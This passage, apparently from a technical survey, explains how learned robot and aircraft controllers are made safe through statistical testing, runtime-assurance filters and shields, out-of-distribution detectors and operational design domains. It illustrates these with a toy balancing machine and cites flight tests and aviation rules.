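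They trained five networks to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi value, each with its own backup policy. To calibrate the networks, they followed the backup policy from 10,000 sampled states and measured how much each network overestimated safety. A conformal margin, with α = 0.06, then determined how early the filter switched to the backup policy. The five filters reduced the failure rate to between 2 and 22 per cent. An ensemble that chose the safest-looking backup policy at each step failed in 4 per cent of trials.

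The worst filter had the widest margin, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best. It therefore switched to its backup policy earliest, often in states that were rare in that policy's training, and the researchers suspect that this caused many of its failures. Adding a margin changed which states the system visited, so the calibration data no longer represented those states.

The researchers therefore added a second stage that tests the finished system on N fresh starts. If k runs fail, they describe the probability of safety with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, which reduces to the 3/N bound when k is zero. The ensemble's two failures in 50 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12 per cent. The ensemble and the best single filter differed by only one crash, so we can't tell from these trials which is safer.

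### From simulation to a robot

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, by Riccardo Curcio, Hongpeng Cao and Marco Caccamo, builds such testing into training. Their program draws random starting states and disturbances from a region and adds every failure to the training set. After each round of training, it restarts the test with new samples. A policy passes if the program can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. By the argument behind the 3/N bound, this takes 459 runs without a failure. Once a policy passes, the program enlarges the region and repeats the process.

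For a cart-pole, the final region was 6.14 times as large as one certified with a Lyapunov function for a linear controller, and for a quadrotor with 12 state variables it was 224 times as large. If these are ratios of volume, the region is about 1.57 times as wide in each direction in both cases. The guarantees also differ in kind, because the Lyapunov certificate is a proof, though only for the simplified model. Four policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning failed in 7 to 20 per cent of scenarios in the larger cart-pole region, even though their training rewards had converged to similar levels.

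The researchers then tested their policies on real machines, using a powerful fan to create wind. The linear controller failed to fly the quadrotor in the wind, while the new policies succeeded. But the 1 per cent bound covers only the simulated scenarios, and the results on the real cart-pole show that it can be a poor guide to performance on hardware. Of two policies that had passed the same statistical test, one, trained with noise in its readings and actions, settled within 86 steps in every reported case, while the other took between 699 and 1,000. An earlier version of the second policy, which had passed the test for the smaller region, failed to stabilise the real machine at all.

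One way to connect simulation to hardware is to measure the gap between them. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures this gap, adds it to the simulator as uncertainty, and takes the worst of N sampled runs. The resulting controllers worked on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap separately for each state and action, with a stated probability that the bounds hold.

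Such a bound extends to unfamiliar states only if there is a known limit on how quickly the gap between the simulator and the real machine grows. Suppose the simulator uses a growth factor of 1.2 and the real factor is 1.25. For leans up to 1, the simulator and the machine differ by at most 0.05. If the engineer assumes that the 0.05 limit holds for every lean, the robust calculation from the previous section gives a safe range up to 3.25, but the real machine falls from any lean above 2.8. If the engineer knows that the gap grows by at most 0.05 per unit of lean, the calculation gives the correct limit of 2.8.

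### How many trials real robots get

Trials on the real robot avoid the simulation gap, but they are expensive. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robot manipulation often use 10 to 60 trials. The table shows how many trials various conclusions require. The first three rows follow from the 3/N argument, the fourth comes from *RoboLab* (2026), and the fifth comes from *Physical AI* (2026).

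| Aim | Independent trials |
|---|---|
| Show a failure rate below 10%, if none fail | 29 |
| Show a failure rate below 1%, if none fail | 299 |
| Show a failure rate below 0.1%, if none fail | 2,995 |
| Estimate a success rate near 50% to within 10 points | about 100 |
| Distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% | about 356 per policy |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes an evaluation by the Toyota Research Institute as one of the more careful ones. The institute ran 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each combination of task, policy and condition. The policies ran in random order, and the evaluators did not know which one was running. Even if all 50 hardware trials succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of trials, so 100 attempts with five new mugs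 provide only five samples of how the robot handles new mugs.

Badithela and colleagues reduce the number of real trials needed by pairing them with simulated ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of many simulated runs. In a small set of paired trials, it succeeds 75 per cent of the time in simulation and 60 per cent in reality. Subtracting the 15-point difference from 80 per cent gives an estimated real success rate of 65 per cent, and the method provides a valid confidence interval around it. In their experiments, this reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent. The method saves no trials if simulated results don't predict the real ones, and the real environments must still be a random sample of those in which the robot will work.

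### Testing widely enough to replace a proof

Real trials, unlike a proof, can include friction, delays and worn parts that nobody modeled, but the resulting guarantee holds only for the distribution the trials were drawn from. Marzari and colleagues also list hybrid methods such as PT-LiRPA, which combines linear bounds on a network with probabilistic reasoning but still gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

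An engineer can make a statistical guarantee less dependent on one distribution by testing over a wider range of conditions than expected in use. If no starting state is more than K times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in the tests. Suppose a controller completes 3,000 trials without failure, with starting states drawn uniformly from some range, and this bounds its failure rate at 0.1 per cent. If the owner then uses only a tenth of that range, K is 10 and the bound rises to 1 per cent. With six state variables, each confined to a tenth of its range, K is a million and the bound is useless. A proof over the same range needs no such factor, because it holds even if the owner always picks the worst starting state.

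## Can a verified backup controller stand in for a verified policy?

Engineers have to redo a proof about a policy whenever the network is retrained. They can avoid this with runtime assurance, which leaves the policy unverified and adds a component that overrules it before it does harm. They then have to prove only that this component keeps the system safe, whatever the policy does. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) describes an architecture that stops unexpected behavior in the learned component from affecting safety.

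A backup controller could prevent some falls that the balancing machine's policy cannot. The policy recovers only from leans below 3.5, but the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation showed that the strongest push can prevent a fall from any lean up to 5.

### A monitor, a switch and a simple backup

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It surrounds a complex controller, such as a learned policy, with a monitor, a switch and a backup controller simple enough to verify. Engineers first prove that the backup keeps the system within a set of safe states. At each step, the monitor predicts where the policy's action would lead. If the next state is in the safe set, the switch lets the action through, and otherwise it uses the backup. The next state is in the set in both cases, so the system always stays safe. Tabbara and colleagues use the same rule, but with a learned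 safe set and a learned backup, so they could give only a statistical guarantee.

For the balancing machine, let the safe set be |x| ≤ 5 and let the backup push towards upright at full strength. At a lean of 4.9, the policy's push of −0.7 would increase the lean to 5.18, outside the safe set, so the backup takes over and reduces it to 4.88. After six such steps the lean is 4.70, and the monitor accepts the policy's action again. The policy's weaker push lets the lean grow to 4.94, so the backup takes over again. The machine keeps swaying between about 4.7 and 5 forever.

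The rule for handing control back can fix this. If the backup keeps control until the lean is below 3.5, it takes 15 steps to get there from 4.9, and the policy then brings the machine upright. Although keeping the machine safe requires no knowledge of the policy, the engineer needs to know where the policy works to choose a threshold that lets the machine recover.

### The nearest safe action

A switch to full strength is abrupt, and often a smaller correction would be enough. A control barrier function filter looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write the problem as

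minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² over ũ

subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)ũ] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u is the policy's action and ũ is the action the machine executes. As in a barrier certificate, h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The plant's state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)ũ, so the first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, so h can't fall at the edge. The constraint is linear in ũ, which makes the problem a quadratic program that a computer can solve at every step.

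In discrete time, the filter for the balancing machine picks the push closest to the policy's that keeps the next lean within 5. At a lean of 4.9, it replaces the policy's push of −0.7 with −0.88, and the lean becomes exactly 5. The only safe push from there is −1, which keeps the lean at 5, so the machine can stay there forever without recovering. A push of −1 at 4.9 would have started a recovery, but the filter made the smallest correction that was safe for the next step.

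An engineer can make the filter act earlier, for example by requiring the distance to the edge to shrink by no more than half per step. The filter then starts intervening at a lean of 4.57 instead of 4.75, but the lean still creeps towards 5. The engineer can also add a Lyapunov condition that requires progress towards the target. At a lean of 4.9, any push stronger than 0.98 would satisfy it. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, describe a version that relaxes this condition whenever it conflicts with safety. They warn that it can deadlock when no safe direction leads closer to the goal, as might happen when a wall stands directly between a robot and its destination.

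How well the filter works depends on the choice of h. The safety limit itself, 6 − |x|, failed as a barrier certificate, and a filter based on it would intervene too late to prevent a fall.

### Filters that keep an escape plan

Finding the largest safe set in advance is usually impractical for a plant with many state variables. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute a smaller one during operation. They start with a small set that a backup manoeuvre never leaves. Their program simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time. The state counts as safe if the simulated run breaks no limit and ends in the small set.

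For the balancing machine, the small set could be |x| ≤ 1, where a push of −0.7x halves the lean. Outside it, the backup pushes at full strength. With an eight-step lookahead, the program accepts leans up to 4.07. With twenty steps, it accepts up to 4.90, close to the true limit of 5.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, apply a similar idea to robot arms working near people. Each plan is a short piece of the intended movement followed by braking to a stop. The program uses reachability analysis to compute all the space that the arm and the person could occupy during the plan, given limits on the person's speed and acceleration and on sensor errors. If the plan passes the check, the arm carries out the intended piece. If it fails, the arm follows the braking part of the last plan that passed, so it still has a proven way to stop.

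Other predictive filters solve an optimisation problem to find the nearest safe action and an escape plan together. *Physical AI* points out that their guarantees assume the solver finishes on time and do not cover every way it could fail.

### Shields for discrete systems

When a system has finitely many states and actions, an algorithm can compute the safe set exactly. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the term "shield" in 2015 for a component that uses such a set to correct another program's outputs.

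Suppose a delivery robot uses one unit of battery at every step, whether it moves or waits, and can recharge only at its base. It fails if the battery runs out anywhere else. The algorithm starts with all the states in which the robot has not failed, and repeatedly deletes any state from which every action leads to failure or to a deleted state. The first round deletes the states with one unit left and at least two steps to base. The second deletes those with two units left and at least three steps to base. When no more states can be deleted, those that remain are the ones in which the robot has enough battery to reach base.

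The shield then blocks any action that leads out of this set. If the robot is five steps from base with seven units left, it may move one step further away. With six units left, it may wait or go home, but not move away. If people or other robots also affect the outcome, the algorithm keeps a state in the set only if at least one action is safe whatever they do.

The control envelopes for cars and aircraft could be used in the same way. VerSAILLE proves in advance that a network always chooses an allowed action, whereas a shield checks each action when the network proposes it. The shield requires much less computation, but it has to work correctly for as long as the machine runs.

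### Learned pilots on real aircraft

Aircraft used runtime assurance before learned policies flew them. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) cites a system on the F-35 fighter that takes control to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Such systems roll the wings level and pull up, which can save a pilot who has lost consciousness.

The best-known flights of learned controllers used the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The Air Current reports that in late 2022 the Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA installed machine-learning agents in the aircraft but left its "safety trips" unchanged. These trips date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. According to the school's chief test pilot, the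 tests were no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They would have struggled to sustain that pace if every new version had needed its own proof. The flights led to dogfights in which the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The safety pilots never used their switch to disengage the agents during the dogfights, though this does not rule out automatic disengagements.

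A human was still the final backup on these flights, and most later programmes have kept this arrangement. In autumn 2025, at least five learned agents flew the X-62A in missile-evasion tests. According to Aerospace America, the crew took over when an agent exceeded the safety parameters. On the F-16s in a newer programme, the pilot can flip a switch to change between AI and human control (DARPA, 2026). The XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, is an exception. AFRL flew it for three hours with machine-learned agents under what it calls a "multi-layer safety framework".

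Singletary and colleagues tested a filter with a formal proof on the X-62A in September 2024. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, and the aircraft receives the command

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where h measures the distance to the edge of the safe set and the constant β determines how late the backup takes effect. At the edge λ is 1 and the backup has full control, while far inside it is almost 0. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft above its minimum altitude, below its maximum and out of forbidden airspace, although the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

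The pilot was human, but the proof does not depend on whether a person or a network issues the commands. A pilot trying to break the limits is also a harder test than a policy that usually stays within them. A network might still change its commands faster than a person can, or expose a weakness that no pilot would think of.

Two problems showed up in flight. The load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the modeled ones. And when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup, as the balancing machine did between 4.7 and 5. A more aggressive backup would reduce this motion but leave the pilot less control.

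Researchers have also combined learned controllers with such filters, mostly in simulation or on small machines. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a filter with a reinforcement-learned controller in a detailed simulation of the X-62A, where tuning the filter's parameters prevented violations. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*.

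AFRL (2026) announced in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite in orbit. The runtime assurance ran in "shadow mode", calculating when it would intervene without actually intervening. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the test pilot school tried out rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within set limits, but gives no results. So there is still little evidence that a proven filter can safely supervise a learned pilot on a full-sized aircraft.

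### A standard for unverified software

The standards organisation ASTM has turned the Simplex idea into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), defines a safety monitor, a switch, a recovery function and an input manager. These components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. The complex function they supervise does not need the usual certification evidence, so it can be a neural network, a part designed for cars, or software whose source code is unavailable.

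A manufacturer can also upgrade the complex function after the first certification with little change to the approval, which is probably the strongest argument for runtime assurance. Unlike a Lyapunov proof, which applies to a single policy, a proof about the filter still holds when the policy is replaced.

The standard helps engineers derive requirements, but they still have to show that their monitor and recovery function meet them. It also doesn't cover how hardware and software are integrated, which is a significant omission. *Physical AI* warns that failures in shared memory, power, scheduling or state estimation can disable a policy and its safeguards together.

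### What frequent intervention costs

A filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from completing its task. Römer and colleagues tested this with diffusion policies, which generate short sequences of actions by gradually refining random noise. The policies had learned three simulated manipulation tasks from 200 demonstrations each. The researchers then added a ball that moved across the table and ran each task 100 times.

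| Method | May touch the ball? | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | Yes | 91% |
| Control barrier function filter | No | 4% |
| Braking along the planned path | No | 69% |
| Braking along the planned path | Gently | 72% |

The barrier filter steered the arm around the ball and into positions that no demonstration had covered, where the policy failed. Braking along the path only delays the arm, so it still passes through familiar positions. The researchers also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that a slow arm would not look unfamiliar. Their headline gain of 68 points compares the filter that allows gentle contact with a barrier filter that does not. When both filters follow the same contact rule, the gain is 65 points. That is still very large, though a better-tuned barrier filter might narrow it.

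Braking does not help if an obstacle stays in the way. Huang and colleagues instead trained vision-language-action models on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different routes, such as curved paths or paths further to the left or right, so when the filter forces a detour, the arm is more likely to be somewhere the model has learned to handle. In tests on a real robot arm with obstacles in its usual path, the rate of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0 to 90 per cent in the best case, with the same number of demonstrations. This suggests that people who collect training data should know that a filter will be active later.

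Interventions do not always reduce success. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter cut the collision rate from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, while the overall success rate hardly changed, at 61.4 per cent compared with 62.9. If only recorded contacts count as collisions, the rate fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. This is a large improvement, but far short of what people would expect from a guarantee.

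On one mission in *Aero-VPA* (2026), a simulated drone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without its shield and in 19 or 20 with it. Across all missions, the shield's barrier rule was active for about 13 seconds per mission on average, and the shield made the drone hold its position about twice. A shield that intervenes this much is partly controlling the drone, so the success rate measures the policy and shield together. Developers who look only at that rate may not notice how often the policy proposes something dangerous.

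### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

A robot arm's backup controller can usually just stop the arm, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Singletary and colleagues had to use a turn as the backup. A car on a motorway may be in more danger after stopping than before, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. For such machines the backup has to drive, fly or balance, and verifying it can be almost as hard as verifying the policy. Verification is still easier in one respect, because the backup doesn't have to perform the task well.

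*FAITH* (2026) addresses a humanoid robot that someone pushes near a protected area. If the robot's learned filter finds no safe action, it aims for the least predicted harm. The developers demonstrated it on a real robot with 29 joints, but they claim no formal guarantee and collected no safety statistics on the hardware. Limiting harm is sensible because a push can leave a robot with no way to avoid a fall, but it is a weaker aim than proving safety, as the work above does.

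### Errors in the filter's own information

If the policy's camera fails but the filter has its own accurate sensor, the machine will still be safe even if the policy proposes nonsense. Runtime assurance can therefore cover unfamiliar observations as well as unfamiliar states, which few of the earlier methods do. This protection disappears if both components use the same faulty reading. Suppose the balancing machine's shared sensor reads 0.1 too low. At a true lean of 4.9, the filter receives a reading of 4.8 and pushes with 0.76 instead of 0.88. The lean becomes 5.12, and no later push can prevent a fall.

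Changed dynamics are harder to cover. If the lean grows by a factor of 1.3 per step instead of 1.2, even the strongest push can't prevent a fall from leans above 3.33. A filter built for 1.2 still accepts every action that it predicts will keep the lean within 5. From a start at 3, the machine goes through the following leans:

| Step | Lean | Push | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −0.70 | Accepts |
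| 1 | 3.20 | −0.70 | Accepts |
| 2 | 3.46 | −0.70 | Accepts |
| 3 | 3.80 | −0.70 | Accepts |
| 4 | 4.24 | −0.70 | Accepts |
| 5 | 4.81 | −0.77 | Corrects |
| 6 | 5.48 | −1.00 | Corrects |
| 7 | 6.13 | – | Machine has fallen |

The filter first intervenes at step 5, three steps after the fall became unavoidable. A filter designed for factors up to 1.3 would have prevented the fall by treating 3.33 as the limit. But like other robust designs, it allows a smaller range. If the true factor is 1.2, it needlessly keeps the machine out of leans between 3.33 and 5.

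The filter's prediction was already measurably wrong at the first step, when its model predicted a lean of 2.90 and the sensor measured 3.20. A full push then would still have saved the machine, but the filter had no rule for handling wrong predictions.

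## Can a system detect that it has left the conditions it was approved for?

The filter could have saved the balancing machine when its growth factor rose to 1.3 if it had had an alarm for wrong predictions. Engineers often handle unfamiliar conditions this way. They show that a system works inside a stated domain, add a detector for departures from it, and have the system switch to a backup controller when the detector fires.

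The domain can then be small enough to allow a proof, but the guarantee for the whole system depends on the detector. If the detector misses a departure, the policy stays in control where no proof applies. If it fires too often, the backup controls the system most of the time.

### What the detectors measure

The simplest detectors score how far the current input is from the training data, using the distance to the nearest training example or an estimate of how densely the data cover the region around it. For the balancing machine, the score can be the lean itself, with an alarm whenever |x| is above 1. Pixel-by-pixel distances between camera images mean little, because a small movement of the camera changes almost every pixel, so developers usually compare features that a network computes from the images. Density estimates can also be badly wrong. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found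 that generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

An ensemble detector raises an alarm when several networks trained on the same task choose different actions. At a lean of 2, for example, the three small balancing networks push with −0.7, −1 and 0.

A system can also compare each prediction of a dynamics model with the next measurement. This check responds directly to changed dynamics, but it is always one step late because the action has to take effect first.

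Failure predictors use the policy's own internal signals. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models. It takes the features from the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into an action, and combines them into one list of numbers per time step. A small network then uses these numbers to estimate whether the run is failing. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, while another processes the whole sequence using a network with memory. Both have only one or two layers, which makes them less likely to overfit and more likely to work on unseen tasks.

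Such signals require little extra computation because the policy already produces most of them. But Wan and colleagues point out that they describe the model rather than the task, so they are only indirectly related to success or failure. For example, the features may look normal while a robot confidently picks up the wrong can of soup.

Engineers can also write the rules by hand. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for removing debris from orbit, with 20 written requirements that cover, for example, the choice of grasping point, the place of contact and the force applied. In experiments with a simulator and a physical testbed, runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced deliberately. Some requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. The experiments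 are good evidence that the monitors work for faults somebody anticipated, but they don't measure how often the monitors would detect other faults.

### Choosing a threshold

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. One method is to record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. By the conformal argument, a new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. The method uses the highest score per run because each run involves many checks. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a run with 100 checks would almost certainly have at least one.

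This method limits false alarms but not missed failures, and the limit may not hold after conditions change. Estimating how many failures the detector misses requires examples of failures, preferably of the kind that will occur in use.

Other methods base the threshold on human help. Wan and colleagues describe HG-DAgger, in which a driver supervises a car as it learns and takes over in unsafe states. HG-DAgger uses those states to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so the trained policy can flag similar states without the driver. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, and adjusts how often it does so to fit a budget for human interventions. Sirius-Fleet, which supervises several robots, relaxes its thresholds as the policies improve.

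The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of failures and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. If the policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, there will be about 45 correct alarms and 48 false ones. If a better policy fails in only 10 runs, there will be 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 85 per cent of the alarms will be false. An operator might start to ignore the alarms, even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

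A detection rate can also include alarms that come too late. If a robot drops a glass and the alarm fires as the glass hits the floor, an evaluation that only checks whether an alarm fired during the run will count this as a success. Detection rates are therefore most informative when reported with the false-alarm rate and the time left to act.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe are different

The table shows how three detectors respond to four situations. The balancing machine runs the original policy, and the growth factor is 1.2 unless the table gives another value. The prediction detector uses a correct model of the original machine.

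| Situation | Outcome if nobody intervenes | Lean above 1 | Networks differ by more than 0.5 | Prediction wrong by more than 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at x = 2 | Recovers | Fires at once | Fires at once | Silent |
| Start at x = 4 | Falls at step 9 | Fires at once | Fires at once | Silent |
| Start at x = 0.5, growth factor 1.8 | Falls at step 14 | Fires at step 8 | Fires at step 10 | Fires at step 1 |
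| Start upright, sensor reads 0.5 too high | Settles at a tilt of 0.7 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

A lean of 2 is out of distribution but safe, because the machine returns to its training range after three steps. The distance and ensemble detectors respond the same way to a lean of 4, from which the machine falls.

With a growth factor of 1.8, the policy fails to correct the lean even inside the training range. It multiplies the lean by 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 at every step, so the lean grows from 0.5 to 1.07 by step 8, when the distance detector first fires. The strongest push can prevent a fall only from leans up to 1/0.8 = 1.25. The lean reaches 1.23 at step 9 and 1.51 at step 10, so a backup has to take over by step 9. The ensemble detector fires too late, as would a distance detector that waited for three high readings in a row, a common way to avoid false alarms.

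The prediction detector flags the new growth factor immediately but gives no warning at x = 4, because the plant there behaves exactly as modelled. It also misses the faulty sensor. The sensor's offset of 0.5 is present in both the current reading and the next. The model multiplies the offset by 1.2 and predicts 0.6, so its prediction is wrong by only 0.1. With a lower threshold, the detector would flag the fault, but it would also flag ordinary disturbances of that size.

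The robot benchmarks also show that unfamiliar conditions are not always unsafe. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would have raised an alarm in every run where something was changed. If each alarm were treated as a prediction that OpenVLA-OFT would fail, the prediction would have been wrong in 92 per cent of runs with changed backgrounds and 37 per cent of runs with changed starting poses.

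### Detecting a loss of performance

Task-driven detection tries to flag only changes that worsen the policy's performance. In 2021, Alec Farid, Sushant Veer and Anirudha Majumdar proposed a version based on PAC-Bayes bounds. They train a policy with a guaranteed limit on how badly it performs on average in the training environments. If it performs so badly in new environments that the limit is very unlikely to still hold, the detector reports a change. New wallpaper that doesn't affect the robot's work will rarely set it off.

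Suppose trials have shown that a policy fails in at most 1 per cent of runs. If that were still true, the chance of two or more failures in ten new runs would be at most about 0.4 per cent, so two failures would be strong evidence that something has changed. This test detects the change only after the policy has failed twice, which may be acceptable for a robot that sorts parcels but not for an aircraft.

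A detector can warn earlier if it monitors a quantity that rises before the failure. For the balancing machine, it could fire whenever the measured lean grows from one step to the next, ignoring leans below 0.25 because noise can make those grow. This rule does not fire at x = 2. It fires after one step both at x = 4 and with the growth factor of 1.8, early enough in each case for a full push to save the machine. The rule is the Lyapunov condition for V = x², checked on the real machine instead of proved for the model. It misses the faulty sensor because it relies on the same readings. Detecting that fault would require a second, independent measurement of the lean.

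A growing lean is also a good warning sign only because this policy should always reduce it. A robot that reaches around an obstacle has to move away from its target for a while, so its designers would need a measure of progress that allows for this.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that, in several settings, an algorithm cannot learn to detect inputs from unknown classes when it has seen only the known ones. The theorems concern classifiers, but the underlying difficulty also affects controllers.

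Suppose the balancing machine's training leans were spread evenly from −1 to 1. One possible fault keeps the lean between 0.9 and 1, and another keeps it between 0 and 0.1. A detector for either fault should fire when the lean is in that fault's range, which would cause false alarms for only 5 per cent of normal readings. But the training data are the same whichever fault occurs, so no algorithm can work out from them which detector to build, and a detector that covered every fault of this kind would have to fire all the time.

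The problem is easy if unfamiliar leans always lie outside the training range. The detector can then fire whenever |x| is larger than it was in any of the n training examples. This rule catches every unfamiliar lean, and its average probability of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1).

Fang and colleagues note that the conditions behind some of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive results in several cases by relaxing the definition of learnability. The stricter standard, uniform learnability, requires a fixed number of training examples to be enough for every problem in a class, while the looser one lets the number depend on the problem. These results are reassuring for somebody who can keep collecting data, but that person may not know in advance how much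 will be enough.

In practice, a restriction on the unknown data is an assumption about what can go wrong. Assuming that unfamiliar states lie outside the training range is reasonable if someone might start the machine at a large lean. The assumption is false if the load might change, because the growth factor of 1.8 first appears at familiar leans. Using more than one reading also helps. A single lean of 0.95 is normal, but twenty in a row would reveal the first fault. Each extra measurement makes more faults detectable, but someone still has to anticipate the fault, or at least the kind of evidence it would leave.

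### Defining the approved domain

An operational design domain (ODD) makes these assumptions explicit. For the balancing machine, it could consist of leans below 2.8, growth factors from 1.1 to 1.25 and an accurate sensor. The edge of this domain is a better place for an alarm than the edge of the training data, because the policy recovers from every state in the domain and the alarm would not fire at x = 2. The machine can estimate its growth factor at each step by subtracting the push from the new lean and dividing the result by the old lean, although noise makes this estimate unreliable when the machine is nearly upright.

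Torens and Gupta (2025), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), list typical ODD parameters for an aircraft: permitted altitudes, lighting, weather (such as rain, snow or fog), and a geofence, which limits where the aircraft may fly. An ODD might, for example, permit operation only between 10 am and 2 pm. A clock, an altimeter and a satellite receiver can check several of these conditions without machine learning. But the list may leave out something that affects the network, such as glare from a wet runway, so a detector that examines the images themselves is still useful.

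In its machine learning guidance, Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the more detailed operational design domain (ODD) of the part that contains the learned model. The ODD determines which data developers collect for training and what they monitor once the system is in use.

The guidance also calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the guidance doesn't settle how to demonstrate this, and they propose a method. They divide each parameter's range into bins and remove combinations of bins that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. Every remaining combination must contain at least one test. A program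 lists any empty combinations, and engineers run new tests there.

Stefani and colleagues use the example of VerticalCAS, a vertical collision-avoidance system. It has 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's climb rate and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest. That makes 6.1 million combinations before counting the previous advice, but the researchers had only 1.97 million data points. They reduced the number of combinations partly by using a single bin for the other aircraft's climb rate. This looks risky, because VerSAILLE found unsafe advice in a similar system once the other aircraft climbed or descended. Stefani and colleagues say they mainly wanted to demonstrate the process, not settle the numbers. Limits based on the physics of the encounter removed roughly 60 per cent of the combinations. For instance, a large altitude difference no longer matters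 when the aircraft are only seconds apart.

A covered bin can still contain failures. If an engineer divides the balancing machine's leans into bins one unit wide, a successful test at x = 3.2 marks the bin from 3 to 4 as covered, even though the machine falls from every lean above 3.5. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. A verifier could go further and prove that the specification holds throughout a bin, at least for networks and plants small enough to analyse.

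### Rules for aviation and road vehicles

EASA has begun turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that organisations would have to define an operational domain for each AI system and show that their training, validation and test data represent it accurately. They would also have to monitor the system in service and detect deviations. The system could not keep learning during operation, so any change to the network would go through a controlled update.

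The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its ODD, or give made-up ones without alerting the crew. This amounts to a reasonable demand for a detector whose output the crew can see, as well as better data.

None of this is binding yet. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) describes the aim as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain" and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment.

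Two restrictions in the 2024 guidance matter most for learned control policies. The guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of these policies. EASA also would at first accept no learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft revision, Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

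A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE drafted ARP6983/ED-324, which describes a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the committee among EASA's collaborators. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that is fixed before use from AI that continues to learn in service. Proofs about a network's weights are suitable only for the fixed kind.

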